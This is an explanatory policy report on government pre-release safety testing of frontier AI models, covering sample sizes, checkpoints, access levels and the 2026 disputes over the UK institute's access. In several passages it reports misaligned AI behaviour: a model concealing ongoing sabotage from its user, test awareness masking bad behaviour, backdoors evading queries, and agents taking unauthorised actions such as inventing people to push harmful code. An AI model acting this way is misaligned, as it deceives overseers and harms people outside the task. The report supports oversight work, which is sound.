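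Comparing models takes many more runs. In the same test, GPT-5.5 scored 1% and GPT-5.4 scored 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, testers need about 2,300 runs of each model. The comparison with Sol is also weaker because AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the two older models.

Repeating a long task many times can fill a testing window. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours. At that length, 300 runs would take almost ten days if testers could do 20 at a time, which is longer than AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Doing all 300 at once might take only a day or so. A developer's limit on how heavily testers can use the model may therefore matter as much as the number of days they get.

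The calculation depends on the runs being independent, and in practice they often are not. Suppose a tester writes ten scenarios and runs each one 30 times, for a total of 300 runs. Suppose also that the harmful act happens every time in one possible scenario out of a hundred and never in the others. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance that all ten scenarios miss it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Repeating the same scenarios does not lower that chance. The tester needs new ones, and writing them takes skilled people and time.

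The formula also depends on testers recognising the act when it happens. In 76% of the cases where Sol continued the sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. Testers who relied only on what the model told the user would catch about a quarter of the cases, and their chance of missing every case in 300 runs would rise from 5% to about 49%. They could catch more by reading the reasoning or checking the work itself, but both take longer.

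More runs don't help if a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. Sol showed some awareness of being tested in 9% of the runs in which sabotage had already begun, so AISI treats Sol's low sabotage rates with caution. METR worries that future models may appear better behaved because training has taught them to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, however long the window, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

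The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes testers sample runs at random. Red teamers search for failures and learn from each attempt, and AISI did not need thousands of runs to find its jailbreaks. This kind of directed search is better for finding out whether a determined attacker could succeed. Random sampling is better for estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and a short window limits it more than it limits directed search.

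### The developers' case for short windows

A developer that delays a release by a month can lose sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. Longer tests also require staff to supervise them, and Charnock and colleagues accept that such tests can interfere with release schedules. They add that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version tested no longer resembles the one released.

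Developers can avoid part of these costs by letting testers in sooner. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the final one. Testing could then run while the developer finishes its own work, with a shorter check at the end. Researchers don't yet know how similar the two models must be. GPT-5.6 is some evidence that a month of testing is commercially bearable, because OpenAI used the time to improve its safeguards as the findings came in. But it is only one case, and OpenAI did not set the schedule entirely alone, because the government had requested a limited preview.

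Developers also worry about the security of unreleased models. A tester might leak trade secrets or a list of weaknesses that would help an attacker. The danger probably depends more on how deep the access is than on how long it lasts. When testers use a model online, it stays on the developer's servers. AISI has described other precautions, such as using code names for companies and for each pre-release test, and limiting access to the staff who need it.

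Developers' concern about security may even be a reason to give testers longer windows. Goyal and colleagues tested how well extra queries and computing power could make up for less access to a model's internal workings. Queries and computing power mattered more than deeper access for measuring whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, but deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a false response as the model's real one. The experiments used small classifiers and, in a third task, open language models, so they provide little direct evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. But where extra queries and computing power can make up for less access, a developer that keeps its model's internals private could offer testers more queries and more time.

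The developers' best argument is that testing continues after release. A model's software and safeguards keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. AISI has said that new tools or prompting methods can justify another test. Even a thorough pre-release test would therefore need a follow-up. After launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI continued outside testing and kept a team ready to respond to new jailbreaks.

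Fixing a closed model later works well for some problems, such as a gap in a filter, but it cannot undo an attack that somebody has already carried out. Later testing also needs special access, because the commercial product has usage limits and safeguards that can hide what the model can do, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

A limited preview is a reasonable compromise. Fewer people can misuse a model at that stage, and the developer can still postpone general release if testers find something serious. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI worked with expert organisations and trusted partners to strengthen its safeguards before the wider launch. OpenAI went ahead with general release although AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks. OpenAI argued that broad access would help defenders, because its tests suggested the models were better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at carrying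 out complete attacks on well-protected targets. That argument is harder to make for GPT-6.2 Astra after its success on the Zero Energy network.

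## Who decides which version of a model is tested?

The developer decides, usually after talks with the testers. Its choice matters because a single product name can cover many versions of a model, and results for the tested version may not hold for the one customers get.

### One name, many versions

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way. Suppose AISI tests a checkpoint from a month before release. If the checkpoint carries out a cyberattack, the released model can probably do so too, because later training usually adds ability. AISI learns much less if the checkpoint fails, because the remaining training may add the missing ability.

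Bad behaviour is harder to predict from a checkpoint, because developers use the last stages of training partly to remove it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card, reports that the most severe incidents in Anthropic's internal testing all came from earlier versions. A tester who saw only those versions might judge the final model too harshly. But later training can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour, so the final version should be tested too.

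Testers who receive a version without safeguards need to know how the developer removed them. Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, so a developer can switch them off without changing the model's weights. Refusal training changes the weights, so a version without it, which developers call a "helpful-only" model, has different weights from the released one. Testers can't use either kind of version to measure how often the released product would refuse.

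Two tests of identical weights can also give different results. Anthropic found that its later model Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation) includes safety instructions. A test without those instructions would understate the website's safety, while a test with them could overstate the safety of another company's product that uses the same model with a different prompt. Charnock and colleagues point out that the software that lets a model act as an agent can also change its performance a lot. The token budget can have a large effect too. A result applies to the released product only as far as its prompt, tools and token budget match those used in the test.

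Updates cause the same problem after release. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That improvement came with a new version number, but a developer could also change a filter or a system prompt without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change.

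### The two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are a good public example of how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

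Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI could not tell how good it was at attacking industrial equipment.

After publishing these results, AISI received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI reported that this checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

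Going from 3 successes to 6 looks like a big improvement, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily chance could produce the gap. Between them, the two versions succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts at The Last Ones. Suppose they were equally good, so that the 9 successes fell among the 20 attempts at random. The chance that the newer version would get exactly *k* of them is

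C(9, *k*) × C(11, 10 − *k*) / C(20, 10)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. Adding up the chances of all splits at least as uneven as 3 against 6 gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.37. In other words, two equally good versions would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version.

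Cooling Tower adds separate evidence that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that all other models scored 0 out of 10 on it. If that includes the earlier version of Mythos Preview, the comparison is 0 against 3, which gives a *p* of about 0.21. That is also weak evidence on its own, but if the newer checkpoint was no better, it must have scored higher by chance in both simulations. An exact test that combines the two simulations, while comparing the versions only within each, gives a *p* of about 0.07, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard.

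Other tests make it more likely that the versions of Mythos Preview really differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It scored an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, separately from the "April" version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. The early version scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The index includes AISI's results, so it is not fully independent evidence.

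AISI did not specify in its April post which checkpoint it tested. Epoch AI attributes the Cooling Tower successes to the version that partners received, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that partners got the newer checkpoint. If both are right, AISI's published pre-release results were for a weaker version than the one Anthropic released. AISI has not said this, but it concluded in May that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change" its estimates.

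The mismatch probably did little damage, because AISI's April findings were already a clear warning. It would matter much more for a model that tested just below a danger threshold. The mismatch also confused the public debate, because some people who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were, according to Epoch AI, partly relying on results for the early version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the partner programme, cites "Mythos Preview" as succeeding on both simulations but doesn't mention that an earlier version had failed one of them.

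### Differences that developers and institutes acknowledge

Anthropic says in the system card for Mythos Preview that all its results come from the final snapshot (its word for a checkpoint), with safeguards, unless it states otherwise. The exceptions include some of the tests for catastrophic risks, which used the helpful-only version. The alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour that Anthropic did not intend, also discusses some incidents from earlier snapshots.

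This is a good rule, because readers know what to assume when there is no label. The card's introductory passage on external testing is vaguer, because Anthropic writes that it gave "the model" to outside groups, including government organisations, without specifying a snapshot.

For its own assessment, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model and considers the trend during training as well as the abilities of the release candidates. An outside tester who gets only one or two versions cannot follow that trend, so has little idea whether a skill has levelled off or is still rising quickly.

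AISI has also acknowledged a difference in set-up. eWeek describes a test in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, which a human rejected.

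AISI said this set-up did not reflect commercial use, so the share of runs with unauthorised actions (about 8%) is not an estimate of what customers would see. The figure may be more informative about how models behave in a developer's own laboratory, where staff sometimes run them without the usual safeguards.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that takes effect on release does not cover a model that only the developer's staff use. Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Before giving staff access, it held a 24-hour internal review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. If a government had tested the model for the 30 days before the announcement, its tests would have started nearly two weeks after Anthropic's staff got access.

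It is also not always clear what counts as a release. In the system card, Anthropic describes its decision to release the model to a small number of partners, but writes in a footnote that "the model has not been released", presumably meaning general release. If a law were equally unclear, a company could argue that giving a model to about 50 organisations, as Anthropic did, was not a release. The American order of June 2026 avoids this problem by counting its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, but there is no such date if a company keeps a model entirely to itself.

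Unreleased models can do harm outside the company that built them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules, which cover a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a company's internal use of models as well as its public products, and also its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

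Outsiders could not test every checkpoint and experimental model. It would be more practical to test a model when its developer first makes it widely available to its own staff. Anthropic already treated that decision as needing a safety review, so an outside test at the same point would not be a strange request.

### What testers may query, see and change

Even when testers have the right version, their access limits what they can find. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels. At Level 1 ("black-box"), testers can only send the model queries and read its output. Level 2 ("grey-box") adds a partial view of the model's internals, and Level 3 ("white-box") gives a full view.

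| Level | What testers may query | What they may see | What they may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unreleased model, checkpoints and helpful-only versions | Answers, the model's reasoning, the system prompt, and how the safeguards work and perform | Filters, by switching them on or off |
| 2 | The same | Also the probability the model gave each token, the filters' responses and the developer's own test methods | Also the weights, by training the model further on their own data, and the way the model picks tokens |
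| 3 | Also the filters, separately from the model | Also the model's internal calculations, details of its training data and the developer's full test reports | Also the internal calculations and the goal of any further training |

Level 1 gives evaluators more access than "black-box" suggests, for at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues consider it the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice. For monitoring after release, the Code asks developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that the same should apply before release, though a developer could dispute this.

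Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for large jumps in ability, and Level 3 when a release decision depends on the results. They think developers could offer Level 2 now. As of January, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Goyal and colleagues argue against relying on queries alone because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the results depend on the testers' skill. Querying has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on a particular behaviour. A model with a backdoor could behave perfectly through millions of queries that lack the trigger. They cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

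Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that more queries would not solve the problem. No behavioural test can prove that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during a test produces the same record as a model without one. They cite research in which simple detectors that read a model's internal calculations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But they accept that the study of models' internals is not yet mature enough to solve the problem alone.

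More access doesn't always bring better results. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four open language models. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to more layers added much less. More access sometimes didn't help at all with kinds of lies that were absent from the training data.

The argument against query-only access is strong when a tester wants to show that a model is safe, but much weaker when the tester wants to warn people that it is dangerous. If a model takes over a simulated network, testers don't need to see its internal calculations to know that it can. A government that mainly wants early warnings can learn a lot from Level 1 access, as long as developers actually supply the checkpoints and helpful-only versions.

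### Would a forced inspection get a better version?

Developers can argue that cooperation already gives governments the versions they most need, including the versions with safeguards turned off that CAISI frequently receives. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI access to several versions of their filters and told them how the safeguards were built and what weaknesses were known.

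An inspector with a legal demand but without the company's goodwill might get less than one the company wanted to help. If the inspector demanded only "the model", the company could hand over the commercial version with every safeguard on. The inspector might not know that a version better suited to testing existed, or how to get the best performance out of it. The company's engineers would know, but they would have little reason to tell the inspector.

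This is a good argument against a badly written inspection right, but a better law could name the versions it covers, including any that the developer used in its own safety tests. Anthropic already had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for that purpose, so handing it over would not have required new training. It would still be hard to compel engineers by law to give useful advice. But developers can withdraw voluntary help whenever they like, and testers would then still have a legal right to the specified versions.

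### How to check that the tested and released versions match

The most exact check is a hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code, so testers could record the hash of the weights they tested and compare it with the hash of the weights that the developer later runs for customers. A mismatch would show that something has changed, but the change may be trivial, such as compression that makes the model cheaper to run.

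A hash of the weights does not cover the filters, the system prompt or the tools, so testers would also need a record of those. And someone trustworthy has to calculate the hash from the copy that serves customers. A tester who uses the model online cannot do this, but an inspector could do it on site, or special hardware could produce a signed record of which file it had loaded.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving testers deeper access without exposing secrets by using secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The same tools could help confirm which version of a model is being tested. Charnock and colleagues expect the tools will have to become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them at scale.

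Comparing behaviour takes less work. Testers can run a fixed set of prompts on both the tested and released versions, with the same safeguards and settings. Counting successes is a poor way to compare the versions, because ten attempts at The Last Ones could not reliably distinguish two that AISI knew to be different. The probabilities the model gives to each token are a more sensitive measure, since even a small change in the weights tends to shift many of them, but testers need Level 2 access to see them.

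A dishonest developer could defeat a comparison of the model's behaviour by secretly sending the testers' queries to the old version. Detecting this could require access to the model's internals, as it did when Goyal and colleagues looked for false responses from small classifiers. In their work, the layers closest to the input were the most useful for detection. Unannounced updates and honest mistakes are probably more common than deliberate substitution, and comparing behaviour should catch many of them.

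Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of a model's behaviour and settings after release. Developers could start more simply by naming the exact version that each outside group tested, listing what changed before release, and keeping the tested version available so that the testers can run their automated tests on both it and the released version. AISI did part of this in May 2026, when it reported that its new results for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint.

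## What has happened when access was refused or stopped?

In the known cases before 2026, AISI lacked access to new models because developers withheld them or provided them late. In June 2026 the US government began to block or delay access too.

### Two early disputes with developers

In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give AISI access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the article that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

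Clark's objection was practical and didn't last long. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June. Clegg's objection was more fundamental, because it implied that an American company should deal mainly with its own government. The White House took a similar position two years later.

The second dispute was about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had made the model available in March, published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, and given AISI access only after release. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model.

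Google's reply did not address timing, which was the point of the complaint. But the Seoul commitments do not require companies to involve governments, so giving AISI the model late did not clearly break them. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about the late safety report, because companies promised transparency in the same commitments. Google had also labelled the March version "experimental", which gave it some basis for arguing that the full release came later, although the public could already use the model.

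### The export restriction of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

On 9 June Anthropic released two more products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. AISI was among the organisations that attacked Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

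At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the letter's instruction to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The instruction took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

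The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, and it is also the source for the claim that CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, though, the government cut off a model over capabilities that older models on the market already had.

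The order's wording covered AISI's British staff, and it is unclear whether they got an exemption. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so some early testers, including the security firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Constantin also reports that the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA may have had little access to lose at that point, because *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026) describes months of talks, starting in late May, on the type and scope of its access.

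Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. The minister also said that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities. A peer then pointed out that the President had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. Early access had let AISI look for risks before release, but it gave Britain no say over whether the models stayed available.

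On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. The legal restriction had ended, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in one of AISI's cyber tests in July, so AISI had the model by then. ENISA got Mythos 5 only on 10 September.

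Anthropic also promised the US government more help, including expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The order had lasted 18 days, and it gave Anthropic a strong reason to heed any later views from Washington about foreign access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts safety efforts around the world.

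### The release of Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to include more partners, in the U.S. and abroad, as quickly as possible.

About ten days later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic had not explained it to AISI either.

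AISI later confirmed the main fact. In a letter published in September, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reports. This is much better evidence than the unnamed officials' accounts in the first reports. It also suggests that Anthropic had not singled AISI out.

The safest claim is that Anthropic's reported refusal to share Mythos 5.1 with AISI before launch was the company's first known refusal after such testing had become routine. The Financial Times called it the first time any developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, which can't be right if Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a major model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that it was a first for Anthropic, but this ignores the company's models from before mid-2024,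 when it had not yet begun to share them.

ITPro also writes that AISI had access to Mythos 5 when it launched in April, but the model launched that month was Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates the debut of Mythos 5 to June, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* calls it an upgrade to Mythos Preview. The change looks more sudden with the correct dates, because AISI was helping Anthropic prepare a launch in June and had no access to the next version less than three months later.

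The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release.

eWeek points out that the refusal left AISI unable to influence the safeguards before launch, though a later review can still find problems. Anthropic had previously changed its defences in response to government researchers' findings. In September 2025 it described giving them systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. American testers could only partly replace AISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

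### The White House request

On Thursday 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that this had been the policy with "every new frontier model".

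A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An official in each country has therefore corroborated the request, but neither spoke on the record. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. No text of the request is public, so it is unclear when the White House made it, whether it had an end date, or what would have happened to a company that ignored it.

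It is also unclear which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The article calls this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But neither company confirmed this, and AISI may have had access to the three models despite the request. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

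A request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal. If the US government takes the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the developer releases the model to everyone on the thirty-first day, AISI gets no time with it before release, even though nobody has refused it access. If general release comes ten days later, AISI has time for its automated tests but probably not for the slower work that follows. The request would do little harm only if the US review ended early or the developer delayed its launch to give AISI time to test.

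### The reversal and the months after it

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Developers could now share models with AISI before release without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for the President, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so again no named official gave the American side.

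Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed the outcome in a speech in London the next day. He said Britain had worked closely with the US government to retain access, and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph attributed the outcome to Narayan's lobbying, while he attributed it to a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had brought ministers and technology executives together.

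The test of Gemini 4 Argon may not show a reversal, because Google may never have stopped sharing its models. Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that had received the request. GPT-6.2 Astra provided better evidence in November. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, TRT Haber reports, so at least one of the two companies shared a new model after the reversal.

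It is harder to tell what happened with Anthropic, because nobody appears to have confirmed by early December that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. In late October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they had noticed they were being tested. AISI may have formed its view by testing newer Anthropic models, but that wouldn't show that Mythos 5.1 was among them. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI said on 1 December that it planned to run further tests with other companies' models, but it didn't name the companies.

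Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The actual interruption may have been longer or shorter, because the date of the request is unknown. For Mythos 5.1 it was certainly longer, since 40 days passed between the model's release and the news of the reversal.

The table shows what is publicly known about AISI's access to the main models of 2026.

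| Model | Released | Did AISI have it before release? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Yes | A UK minister, in Hansard |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes for Fable 5. The minister also said "Mythos", which could mean either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. | Anthropic and Hansard |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | AISI's letter, reported by The Indian Express |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes | The Cabinet Office, quoted by ITPro |
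| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not confirmed either way | Kelly suggests not |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn | AISI was testing it on 12 October | The UK's AI minister, quoted by The Indian Express |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes | OpenAI, quoted by TRT Haber |

### Why did AISI not get Mythos 5.1?

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold the model. This is the most likely explanation, but public evidence does not prove it. Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch, and the White House could have made the request before or after 1 September.

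Three things suggest that the government was involved from the start. Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the government on access for other partners, and Anthropic had said the same about Mythos 5 in June. The senior official said the policy already existed. Anthropic also had no obvious reason of its own to exclude AISI, whose earlier tests had helped the company improve its safeguards.

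Even if the policy covered every new frontier model, this explanation could still fit with AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The official described the policy as the United States going first, so OpenAI could have waited for the American review and still left AISI some time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, with no later public launch that would have given AISI time to test it first.

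The decision could also have been Anthropic's alone. Less than three months after an order had forced it to switch off two products, the company may have expected the government to object and held the model back without being asked. If so, the June order affected foreign testing well after the government had lifted it. Anthropic still made a choice, because nothing public suggests that it was under a legal ban in September like the one in June.

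Security or protectionism could explain the government's request. The official's security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can help attackers once it spreads, and defenders benefit from a head start. AISI's tests had also gone wrong in July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the testing. No official seems to have cited that incident as a reason for the request, but it shows that giving a model to a foreign tester carries some risk.

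The security argument is less convincing as a reason to make AISI wait for a model that American companies already had. AISI is part of an allied government and has handled unreleased models before, including some with their safeguards off. If those companies could use Mythos 5.1 safely, AISI probably could too. Making AISI wait also carried a security risk, since another team of testers might have found weaknesses before an attacker did.

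UK officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The senior official's other reason, that "they're American companies", suggests that nationality mattered as well as security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks the US government increasingly sees the country's lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

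McBride may prove right about the long term, but the events of the autumn better fit a less deliberate policy, in which officials wanted the United States to go first and had not thought much about how this would affect AISI. The administration dropped its request within weeks, and ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, during the dispute. A government with a settled policy of keeping American models from foreign testers would probably have held out longer.

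### Access needed two consents

AISI could test an American model before release only if the developer was willing to share it and the US government did not prevent it. In 2024 the developers were unwilling. In June 2026 Anthropic had been cooperating with AISI when the US government ordered it to cut off access for foreigners. In September the government made a request, and Anthropic probably complied. Britain could lobby the developers and the US government but could not compel either to provide access.

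The US government made its June refusal legally binding, but its agreement in October only removed its objection and did not require any company to share anything. OpenAI or Anthropic could still decline AISI's next request for its own reasons, and Britain would then have to start again with the company.

Diplomacy got AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks, while a law might have taken years. But neither government has published an agreement that says how long the new arrangement will last or which models it covers. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 dispute that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

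When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. In his London speech, he was due to argue that Britain should develop more of its own technology to gain a greater say over how AI develops.

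## Why do developers cooperate, and what has it produced?

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a developer hand over a model, so the developers that do presumably expect to gain something. They often say that governments know more than companies do about threats to national security.

### What developers gain

Microsoft gave this reason when it reached agreements with both institutes in May 2026. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for such threats depends on expertise "uniquely held by" bodies like CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

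Much of what makes a question about nuclear weapons dangerous, for example, is secret, so a company would struggle to write a good filter alone. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a filter that came out of the company's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic already uses the filter on conversations with Claude and says early results are good.

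Saving money is probably a minor reason for developers to cooperate, even though taxpayers pay for the government's testers. OpenAI had already put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing by September 2025, so it could clearly afford testers' time, but intelligence about real attackers is much harder to buy.

Cooperation can also improve a company's reputation. In *Early lessons*, AISI told developers that an independent check on their safety claims supports public confidence. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes a similar point and lists wider adoption of AI among the benefits.

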